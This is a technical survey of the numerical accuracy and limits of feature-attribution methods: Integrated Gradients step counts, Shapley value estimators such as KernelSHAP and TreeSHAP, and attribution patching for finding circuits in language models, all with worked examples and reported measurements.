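The function F = min(1000x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.001 and then stays flat. The exact score at x = 1 is 1. With 50 steps and the gradient taken at the far end of each step, the first point is at 0.02, where the function is already flat. Every gradient is therefore zero, and so is the only feature's score, which violates sensitivity. Using the near ends instead gives a score of 20, because the first point is at 0, where the gradient is 1,000. Adding steps doesn't steadily improve the score. The far-end sum gives 0.999 with 1,001 steps but only 0.50 with 1,999.

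The gap in this last example is 100%, so the check catches the error. But errors of this kind can also cancel. Consider

F = min(1000x₁, 1) − min(1000x₂, 1) + x₃

at (1, 1, 1). The exact scores are 1, −1 and 1. With 50 steps the computed scores are 0, 0 and 1. They add up to the correct total of 1, so the gap is zero, although two of the three features have wrongly scored zero.

These examples show that a small gap is not sufficient reason to trust an attribution method, although Cui and Fan argue that it is. A method can also force the gap to zero without making the scores accurate. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) measures how much the output changes at each step and divides that change among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. The shares always add up to the change, so the method satisfies completeness with any number of steps, but it violates linearity. For F =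 x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 1 and −1, but IDGI gives 0 and 0 because the output never changes along the line. *IG-Lens* (2026) uses a related estimator to divide a transformer's output among its layers, and acknowledges that the number of steps then no longer controls how accurately the scores add up. For both methods, a zero gap can't be used to tell whether there were enough steps.

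A better test is to double the number of steps and compare each score. This detects the error in the difference of squares, but not in the three-feature function, where 50 and 100 steps give identical scores.

### Gaps on real networks

Swain and Singhi measured the gap for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) measured it for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on photographs of pill bottles.

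| Steps | InceptionV3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | – |
| 32 | 37.4% | – |
| 64 | 16.6% | – |
| 128 | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 256 | – | 0.9% |
| 512 | – | 0.2% |

InceptionV3 misses the 5% target even with 128 steps. The transformer's figures are much lower, but they are averages over 50 photographs, so errors on different photographs may have cancelled out. The line also started from an average photograph rather than a black image. For three other classes, the gap at 512 steps ranged from 0.05% to 1.1%.

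Language models often need hundreds of steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. A Qwen model converged more slowly, and the study used 1,000 steps for it.

People often use attributions only to rank features. Two neighbouring features can't swap places unless the combined error in their scores is at least as large as the difference between them. Lucatelli and colleagues compared rankings for a forecast made during Hurricane Laura in 2020. With four steps, the gap was 0.6% for a temperature prediction and 1.2% for a rainfall prediction. Increasing the number of steps to 64 swapped only one pair among the ten highest-ranked inputs. Other forecasts had larger gaps, sometimes above 5%, and Lucatelli and colleagues recommend eight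 steps for users with a graphics card.

Michiels and colleagues report a median gap of 0.0033, in units of the model's output, for a network that analyses the activity of 6,941 genes. They consider errors of this size unlikely to affect rankings, but did not test this. For linear models, whose gradients are constant, they found a gap of less than a ten-millionth of the output difference, about what rounding alone would cause.

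Other studies found larger errors in the scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, calculated exact scores for three classifiers of small colour photographs. When they computed the usual sum with enough steps to pass the completeness check, its scores were still off by 25% to 45% on average. This is the strongest evidence that the cancellation in the examples above also happens in trained networks, although the average error can't be used to tell how many rankings changed.

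Liu and colleagues saw something close to the sudden rise in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They scored every route a signal could take through one neuron. With eight steps, the gap for the whole network was already below 1%. Yet for 179 of 1,012 images, all 16,384 routes through that neuron scored exactly zero, because the neuron was inactive at every point the program sampled. With 16 steps, this happened for 38 images. The missing scores were probably small, since the neuron was active on only a short stretch of the line. At 64 steps, the list of strongest routes overlapped the 512-step list by more than 90% for the vast majority of images.

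Using too few steps can also change a study's conclusion. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) applies path integrals to a language model's internal activations. Its main effect was 0.06 with one step, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.26 with seven steps.

### Why error bounds are hard to obtain for ReLU networks

The error bound for the far-end sum is 1/(2m) times the integrand's steepest slope, so, like the trapezoid rule's bound, it requires a smooth integrand. The integrand in Integrated Gradients is a gradient, which in a ReLU network stays constant until some ReLU switches on or off, and then jumps. Its slope is zero between jumps and doesn't exist at them, so the bound doesn't apply.

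A cruder bound allows for jumps. The error is at most their total size times the feature's distance from its baseline, divided by m. For min(1000x, 1), there is one jump of 1,000, so the bound for 50 steps is 20, close to the near-end sum's actual error of 19. A deep network can have thousands of jumps on a single line. Bounding their total size from the weights alone means multiplying limits from layer to layer, which gives a bound that is far too large, as with Lipschitz constants.

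Finding the jumps is more useful, and finding all of them makes an error bound unnecessary. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, ExactLine, follows the line through the network one layer at a time and records every point at which a ReLU switches. The gradient is constant on each piece between these points, so one evaluation at the midpoint, multiplied by the length of the piece, gives that piece's exact contribution. For min(1000x, 1), which has two pieces, the score is 1000 × 0.001 + 0 × 0.999 = 1. This takes two gradient evaluations, while the far-end sum needed more than 1,000.

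ExactLine works only for piecewise-linear networks, which excludes the attention and normalization layers in transformers. It can also be slow. According to Swain and Singhi, it takes about 14,000 gradient evaluations per image for large models.

If the gradient only rises or only falls along the line, the exact integral lies between the near-end sum and the far-end sum, so the two sums bound it. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses this to bound the error for a network with one layer of softplus units, which are smooth approximations of ReLUs. In deeper networks the gradient can both rise and fall, so both sums may lie on the same side of the integral. The paper also proves that the sum converges faster when the softplus units are smoother. But if a developer replaces the ReLUs in an existing network to get faster convergence, the scores explain the smoothed network instead of the original,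 which is another substitution error.

### Choosing better points

Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, uses the same number of points but concentrates them where the gradients change fastest. It starts from an approximate error bound for the near-end sum, which is half the total, over all steps, of the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's length. To keep this total small, steps should be half as long where the gradient changes four times as fast. RiemannOpt estimates the rates of change from 200 images, finds the positions that minimise the bound, and uses those positions for every image. For InceptionV3, the gradients change fastest about a tenth of the way along the line, where the picture starts to emerge from the black baseline.

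This reduced the gap from 70.8% to 40.4% with 16 points and from 16.6% to 12.3% with 64. With 128 points it made almost no difference. The improvement was larger for a variant of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image, where 16 well-placed points matched 64 evenly spaced ones. RiemannOpt works with any differentiable network, but it offers no guarantee for an individual image, because its bound is approximate and it chooses the points from averages over other images.

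*Gauss–Legendre* rules specify both the positions of the points and their weights. With m points, such a rule is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. A single point, halfway along the line, gives the exact scores for the product and the difference of squares. This guarantee doesn't cover gradients with jumps. For min(1000x, 1), a 50-point rule gives 1.45 instead of 1, because only one point falls on the steep part and its weight is too large.

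Feng and colleagues therefore changed the network so that the rule could integrate its gradient exactly. Their network, which classifies graphs such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, replaces each ReLU with z + θz², where θ is learned during training. Everything else in the network is linear, so each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial. After L blocks the output has degree at most 2^L and its gradient at most 2^L − 1, so a Gauss–Legendre rule with 2^(L−1) points gives the exact integral. For their four-block network, the gradient has degree at most 15 and eight points are enough. With eight points, the gap they measured was only single-precision rounding error.

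Compared with a standard network of the same design, the polynomial network was less than one percentage point less accurate on four benchmarks and 0.7 points more accurate on the fifth, though on one benchmark it trained for eight times as many passes through the data. The design restrictions are more serious than this small loss of accuracy, because the network can't use ReLUs, attention or the usual normalization layers, and the scores must explain its raw output rather than a probability. The number of points also doubles with every block, so ten blocks would need 512 and twenty would need 524,288. Repeated squaring can make the numbers inside a deep network grow very large, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling layers don't guarantee stability.

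They also tested whether exact scores gave better explanations. They scrambled the features of the highest-scoring parts of each graph and measured how far the predicted probability fell, then repeated the measurement keeping only those parts. On the same polynomial networks, ordinary Integrated Gradients with 50 points did almost exactly as well as the exact method.

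## Shapley values and the estimators that replace them

Integrated Gradients needs gradients, which decision trees don't have. Shapley values need only the model's outputs, so they work for any model, but calculating them exactly requires running the model on an enormous number of feature combinations. Programs therefore use estimators, and these differ in which of the Shapley value's guarantees they keep.

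### The exact value

A *value function* v assigns a number to every set of features S. In attribution, v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in S are known. Adding feature i to S changes the value by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the feature's contribution to S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weight is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula gives the feature's average contribution over all orders.

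Take the model F = 4x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + 6x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with any absent feature set to 0. The table shows what each feature contributes in each order.

| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **7** | **3** | **2** |

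The average divides each term of F equally among the features in it, so x₁ gets all of the 4, half of the 2 and a third of the 6.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies the four axioms described earlier, which concern the value function. They are efficiency (completeness), symmetry, linearity, and the *null player* axiom, which gives a score of zero to a feature that contributes nothing to any set. Here efficiency makes the scores add up to 12.

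Three features have 2³ = 8 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 50 have about 10^15. In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025), brute force could handle at most 20 features in 20 seconds.

### What an absent feature means

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the user must choose a replacement. A *baseline* value function inserts a fixed value, such as 0. A *marginal* one inserts values from other examples in the data and averages the outputs. A *conditional* one averages the outputs only over examples that share the known features' values.

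*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows how much the choice between marginal and conditional value functions matters. Suppose a model returns y² and ignores x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2 with equal probability, but one very rare example has x = 5 and y = 5. The model returns 25 for that example, and its average output is about 2.5. With the marginal value function, x scores 0 and y scores 22.5. With the conditional value function, x and y score 11.25 each, because knowing either feature identifies the rare example and raises the value to 25. The four axioms still hold for the conditional value function, but a user who reads them as statements about the model will conclude that the model uses x.

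The same thing happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features, and the conditional scores for the other seven were not zero. If every value in a dataset is unique, as can happen after someone adds a little noise, any one feature identifies the example, so all the features get the same conditional score whatever the model does.

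The marginal value function avoids this but runs the model on combinations that may never occur, such as an adult's height with an infant's weight. A dishonest developer can choose the model's outputs for those combinations without affecting real predictions. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) cites earlier work that used this to make an unfair model look fair.

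Estimation error is the distance between the computed scores and the exact scores for a given value function, and more samples reduce it. Changing the value function changes the exact scores, and more samples don't remove that difference. The axioms also don't determine a unique attribution method. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Both methods satisfy the four axioms when the axioms are stated for the model, and Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many others do too.

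### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

*Permutation sampling* draws random orders and averages each feature's contributions across them. In the example, the single order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives 4, 2 and 6 instead of 7, 3 and 2. The sum is still 12, because the contributions in any one order add up to the total. A null player scores exactly zero, since it contributes nothing in any order. Symmetry holds only approximately, because one of two interchangeable features may come late in more of the sampled orders than the other.

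*KernelSHAP* treats the problem as a regression. It looks for scores such that, for each set S, the scores of its members add up to roughly v(S) − v(∅). The squared error for a set of s features has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. A constraint forces all the scores together to add up to the correct total. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), proved that the regression over all sets gives the exact Shapley values. In practice KernelSHAP uses a random sample of sets.

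With an extremely small sample, the constraint can misrank features. Suppose the program evaluates only {x₁} and {x₂} in the example. Their values are 4 and 0, so x₁ scores 4, x₂ scores 0, and the constraint gives x₃ the remaining 8. The sum is correct, but the least important feature gets the highest score. If the model is instead x₁x₂, the same sample gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, so all the credit goes to x₃, which the model doesn't use.

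A completeness gap of zero is no evidence that either method used enough samples. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that KernelSHAP's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many sampled sets. They also derive a formula for the error's standard deviation in large samples. In a test with four features, the formula was already accurate for 256 sampled sets.

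### TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP

*TreeSHAP* uses the structure of decision trees to make exact computation fast, usually with a value function of its own. When the tree tests an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that this implicitly assumes "the distribution generated by the tree". Mayer and Wüthrich describe this value function as conditional, and say this is a main reason TreeSHAP and the sampling methods usually give different scores.

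The scores can therefore depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose a tree returns 1 if y is high and 0 otherwise, but tests x first, even though x doesn't affect the output. The test on x sends half of the training examples left, where 90% have a high y, and half right, where 10% do. For an input that goes left and has a high y, the value function is 0.5 with neither feature known, 0.9 with only x known, and 1 whenever y is known. The Shapley values are then 0.2 for x and 0.3 for y. A tree that computes the same function by testing only y gives 0 for x and 0.5 for y. TreeSHAP is exact for both trees, but their value functions differ.

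Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks. It computes Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them backwards, layer by layer. It builds on the earlier method DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), DeepLIFT preserves efficiency at each layer but gives biased estimates.

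*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) explains where DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule treats all of a neuron's inputs as one group and divides the group's score among them in proportion to their weighted changes. Its RevealCancel rule groups positive and negative changes separately. For ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives 2 and −1. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, which RevealCancel also gives here because each group contains only one input.

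The layer-by-layer method can give wrong scores even when the scores for every component are exact. Sundararajan and Najmi use the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, where the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies by x₃, the method gives 1/2 to x₃ and splits the other 1/2 equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network computes x₂x₃ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both results violate symmetry. A network that subtracts the second arrangement from the first always outputs 0, so every feature is a null player, yet the layer-by-layer scores are −1/4, 0 and 1/4.

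The table shows which axioms each method satisfies when a user reads the axioms as statements about the model. The entries for every method except TreeSHAP are based on a baseline value function.

| Method | Efficiency | Null player | Symmetry | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | exact | exact | approximate | exact |
| KernelSHAP | exact | approximate | approximate | exact |
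| TreeSHAP | exact | can fail | can fail | exact |
| Deep SHAP | exact | can fail | can fail | exact |

Linearity is exact for the sampling methods only if both models use the same samples. For TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP, the two models must stay separate, with only their outputs added, like the trees in a forest. Using more samples improves every entry marked "approximate" but can't fix those marked "can fail".

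### How many samples are enough

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give bounds for permutation sampling that hold for any finite number of orders. If a feature's contributions span a range r, the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ once the number of orders m is at least

ln(2/δ) × r² / (2ε²).

For a model that outputs a probability, every contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r is 2. Keeping the error for one feature to at most 0.01 with 95% confidence requires sampling 73,778 orders. For the bound to hold for 50 features at once, a user can set δ to 0.001 for each, which raises the number to about 152,000. Each order takes about 50 evaluations of v, so the total is about 7.6 million. That is far fewer than the 10^15 needed for an exact calculation, but still a lot for one explanation. With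 a marginal value function and 100 background examples, each evaluation requires running the model 100 times.

If the standard deviation σ of the contributions is known, fewer orders can be enough. Maleki and colleagues' other bound is m ≥ σ²/(δε²). With σ = 0.1 and the same targets for one feature, 2,000 orders are enough.

The usual normal approximation would require only about 385 orders, but Maleki and colleagues object that its error at finite sample sizes is unknown. Suppose a feature contributes 1 in 1% of orders and 0 in the rest. There is a 37% chance that every contribution in a sample of 100 orders is 0. A program that estimates the variance from such a sample would report a score of 0 with no uncertainty, when the true score is 0.01. The same objection applies to Mayer and Wüthrich's error formula, although it did well in their test.

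**Stratified sampling** divides the orders into groups with similar contributions, such as by the feature's position in the order, and samples each group separately. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least three of its five features are present. A feature then contributes 1 if it comes third and 0 otherwise. One sample for each position gives the exact score, 1/5. With five unrestricted random orders, the feature has a 33% chance of never coming third and so scoring 0.

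**Paired sampling** uses each order together with its reverse. When two features interact, the one that comes later gets all the credit for the interaction. Reversing the order gives that credit to the other feature, so averaging the two splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single pair gives the exact scores if no interaction involves more than two features. In the running example, the order x₁, x₂, x₃ and its reverse average to 8, 1 and 3, which is not exact because the last term of F involves three features. Without that term, they average to the exact scores, 5, 1 and 0.

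KernelSHAP can pair each set with its complement, which Rozemberczki and colleagues say speeds up convergence about tenfold. Adding the complements of {x₁} and {x₂} in the earlier example changes the scores from 4, 0 and 8 to 8, 4 and 0. The ranking is now correct, but x₃ scores 0 instead of 2.

Instead of asking only how far each estimate is from its exact value, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) relax the axioms themselves in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*. Their main application is pricing training data, where the "players" are training examples. They found that sampling can assign different values to two identical examples, so their owners would receive different payments. Their definition allows each estimate a tolerance of ε₁|φ| + ε₂, where φ is the exact value, and requires three things to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

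- The estimate for a worthless example is at most ε₂ in size.
- The estimates for two examples of equal value differ by at most the sum of their tolerances.
- If one example is never less useful than another and sometimes more useful, its estimate is not lower by more than the sum of their tolerances.

The definition leaves out efficiency and linearity, and it allows a slightly better example to receive a slightly lower price. When the estimates share the same orders, the number of contributions to evaluate grows at most in proportion to n²/(ε₁²δ). Zhou, Xu and colleagues call the growth linear in n when the estimates are independent, but their formula for that case also grows as n² when n is large. In data pricing, evaluating a single contribution can require training a model, so their algorithm gives the next sample to the example with the least reliable estimate instead of sampling all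 examples equally.

### Measured errors and rankings

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the error directly by comparing exact Shapley values with estimates from a KernelSHAP-style regression that used paired sampling. They used support vector regression models, for which they can compute exact values quickly. Their error measure adds up the relative errors of all the features, so the last column of the table shows that sum divided by the number of features.

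| Features | Sets sampled | Total relative error | Average per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | about 0.005 | 0.05% |
| 50 | 200 | above 9 | above 18% |
| 50 | 10,000 | above 1 | above 2% |
| 50 | 100,000 | about 0.05 | 0.1% |

With ten features, 200 sets are about a fifth of all possible sets, but with 50 they are a negligible fraction. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that sampling is unreliable for large numbers of features, but an average error of about 2% may be acceptable for many uses. Relative error can also exaggerate the problem, because a tiny error is large relative to a score close to zero.

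As with Integrated Gradients, whether errors change the ranking of features depends on the gaps between their scores. An average error of 18% could easily reorder features whose scores differ by 10%.

Direct evidence on rankings is weaker. Mohammadi and colleagues also built datasets with 50 features, 17 of which affected the outcome, and counted how many of those 17 each method ranked in its top 17. The sampling methods, which used 500 or 1,000 sets, had lower success rates as the outcome became a more complicated function of the features. The exact method did as well or better on all three tasks, but it also used a different value function, so sampling error may not have caused the difference.

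### An exact algorithm that fails through rounding

Linear TreeShap does the same task as TreeSHAP faster, and it is also exact in real arithmetic. But in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026), Linear TreeShap's numerical error was up to 10^15 times that of a stable method.

Linear TreeShap uses polynomials to avoid listing every set of features. For example, in (1 + 2y)(1 + 3y) = 1 + 5y + 6y², the coefficient 5 is the sum over the sets of one factor (2 + 3), and 6 is the product for the set of two (2 × 3). A product of 20 such factors combines about a million sets into 21 coefficients. To save time, the algorithm stores each polynomial as its values at fixed points and later recovers what it needs by inverting a Vandermonde matrix.

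That matrix is ill-conditioned. Its condition number grows exponentially with the depth of the tree and exceeds 100,000 at depth 20. By Rump's rule of thumb for linear systems, a computation at that depth loses about five of the 16 digits in double precision, which is harmless for most explanations. In much deeper but otherwise ordinary trees, the errors can destroy the result without an attacker.

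One of the two repairs Li, Yu and Low tried was to replace the fixed points with complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle. This reduces the condition number to 1, the lowest possible, but in deep trees some intermediate values then underflow and the error still grows, though less severely.

Their other fix, TreeGrad-Shap, avoids the matrix. It computes the Shapley value as an integral over t from 0 to 1 of a feature's expected contribution when every other feature is present with probability t. For a tree of depth D, this expected contribution is a polynomial in t of degree at most D − 1, so a Gauss–Legendre rule with about D/2 points gives the exact integral, as it did for the polynomial networks in the work on Integrated Gradients. The rule's weights are positive and sum to 1, so it averages rounding errors instead of magnifying them. TreeGrad-Shap's running time grows at the same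 rate as Linear TreeShap's.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that the same instability starts at around 50 features when they apply this kind of polynomial method to their own models. Their algorithm avoids it by building the coefficients directly, with only additions and multiplications.

### Questions that exact scores do not answer

People often use a Shapley value to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial analysis in which Liu and others interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that methods satisfying completeness and linearity, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, cannot support such conclusions in general, even when computed exactly.

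The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". For any decision rule, the worst-case success rates on models of each kind add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the feature any desired score. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have the same score.

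The theorem assumes that some background data lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the class of models is flexible enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient answers the user's question correctly.

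The scores can mislead even for very simple models. One example is F = ax² − x at x = 1, with background data whose mean is 0 and mean square is 0.75. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at F(1) minus the average output. This equals a/4 − 1, while the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1. When a = 1, the score is −0.75, although raising x raises the output. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope have opposite signs 31% of the time.

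Bilodeau and colleagues state a general version, in which the signs disagree at least a quarter of the time, but the printed conditions are too weak to guarantee this. Those conditions allow a background consisting of the single point 0.9, and with that background the signs disagree less than 1% of the time in this example. The score predicts the slope better when the background is closer to the input.

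A worst-case theorem does not show whether trained networks behave this badly, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight tabular and image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again. Their own reference answers took only 20 runs per feature and input.

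Li, Yu and Low (2026) study how to find a set of features that gives a high output on its own while the remaining features give a low one. They prove that for any linear attribution method and more than three features, there are two sets for which using the scores to decide which is better is no more reliable than a coin flip. This is because a linear method compresses the values of all 2ⁿ subsets of n features into n scores, so very different value functions can end up with the same scores. Their alternative searches for a good set directly and satisfies all the axioms they consider except linearity and efficiency. On nine datasets, it ranked the most helpful features clearly better than Shapley values and their variants did, and was competitive at identifying the least helpful ones.

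Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, judge a ranking by adding players one at a time from the top and summing the values of the resulting sets. In two of their four-player games, U and V, ranking by Shapley value gives the best of the 24 possible orders, which is 4, 3, 2, 1 for U and 1, 2, 3, 4 for V. By linearity, each player's Shapley value in the combined game U + V is the sum of that player's values in U and V. These sums rank the players 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the worst of the 24 orders. Li, Liu and colleagues found this example by random search and say that many others exist, but this doesn't show how often adding Shapley values produces a poor ranking in practice.

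By definition, Shapley values still divide the difference between an output and a reference value among the features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't dispute the impossibility theorem, but they also defend a more practical use. Scientists often average the size of a feature's scores over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. The paper first shows that this can go wrong, using a function constructed on data that form a ring. One feature's score is exactly zero at every point of the ring, although the function depends on that feature. This happens because the marginal value function also evaluates the constructed function at points off the ring, where its values were chosen to cancel the feature's effect.

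To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the scores, so that every combination of feature values can occur. They prove that if a feature's average score on the shuffled data is small, removing the feature changes the model's predictions on that data only slightly. This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the score at a single input, because cancellation can hide a feature's effect there but not at every point of the shuffled data.

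The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP as people run it, however inaccurate its estimates of the Shapley values are, so there is no need to bound the approximation error. The method is somewhat conservative, because a feature that matters only for unrealistic combinations of feature values can still get a large average score, and the user would then keep it unnecessarily.

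## Linear approximations to interventions in language models

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients usually score a model's inputs. To learn how a language model works, researchers also score its internal components, such as neurons and *attention heads*, the units that move information from earlier words to later ones. They are usually looking for a *circuit*, a small set of components that together produce one behaviour. The evidence for a circuit comes from an experiment, so the ideal here is a measurement rather than a theorem.

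### Measuring an effect and estimating it

*Activation patching* uses two similar prompts. The first might be "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which a good model completes with "Mary". The second has different names. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation from the second. Later layers then compute their results using the replacement. The component's effect is the resulting change in a score, such as the log-probability of "Mary".

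Apart from rounding, the result is correct by definition for that pair of prompts and that score. But measuring every component takes a lot of compute, because each needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Measuring them all would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

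*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. If a component's activation is *a* on the first prompt and *a* + *δ* on the second, the estimated effect is the gradient of the score at *a*, multiplied by *δ*. This is Integrated Gradients with a single step, applied to an internal activation.

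Researchers often use the estimates as a filter and then measure the components with the highest estimates. An overestimate then leads to one unnecessary run. An underestimate is more serious, because the researcher may never measure that component.

### What the linear estimate leaves out

Let M(t) be the score after the activation has moved a fraction t of the way from a to a + δ. The true effect is M(1) − M(0), and the estimate is the slope at the start, M′(0). By Taylor's theorem, the error is

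M(1) − M(0) − M′(0) = ½M″(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) [M″(t) − M″(0)] dt.

The first term on the right is the *curvature term*, and the integral is the remainder. If the score's second derivatives change by at most L₃ per unit of distance, then M″(t) differs from M″(0) by at most L₃ × t × ‖δ‖³. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6. Halving the size of the patch would halve the estimate, divide the curvature term by 4 and divide this bound by 8. But the two prompts determine the size of the patch, which may be large.

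The estimate can be badly wrong for attention. A head divides its attention among earlier tokens with the *softmax* function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one token's score changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its lead over the others. Suppose s is 8 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, and the model's output changes by the same amount as the weight. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, so the true effect is −0.880. But at s = 8 the softmax is *saturated*, meaning that its output barely responds to its input. The gradient there is 0.000335, and multiplying it by the change in s, −10, gives an estimate of −0.0034, which is about 260 times too small.

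Adding the curvature term changes the estimate only to −0.020. The curve is almost flat and almost straight at s = 8, so nearly all of the error is in the remainder.

### Early tests

The first comparisons with measured effects showed poor agreement. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effects of connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. When they gradually changed the activations of the worst outliers, the metric levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change.

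The estimates were still useful for finding circuits, because separating important connections from unimportant ones takes less accuracy than measuring their effects. Keeping the connections with the highest estimates recovered circuits that people had already found by hand, and in two of three tasks it did so better than an earlier method based on real patching.

Syed and colleagues also point out that the method can't work when the score is the KL divergence, a common choice that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any patch and can't go below zero, so its gradient there is zero, which makes every estimate zero.

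Kramár and colleagues studied models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two main causes of missed components. One is saturated attention, as in the example. They address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all the components that set attention scores takes less computation than two extra runs.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01. The proposed remedy blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates, because the effects are unlikely to cancel in all of them. This needs one backward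 pass per layer.

They also devised a statistical check for effects that the filter missed. The program patches random subsets of the components that the filter rejected. For each component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A t-test then gives an upper limit on the largest missed effect, at a chosen confidence level. The limit relies on the assumptions that effects roughly add up when several components change at once and that the data are roughly normal. It is therefore weaker than the Clopper-Pearson bound in randomized smoothing, which needs neither assumption.

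A linear approximation's accuracy on one model is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from images and text. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. In π0.5, the type of change with the largest positive estimated effect had a negative measured effect.

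### Adding the curvature term

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tried to predict which estimates are wrong. Earlier corrections focused on nonlinear steps next to the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than not correcting them.

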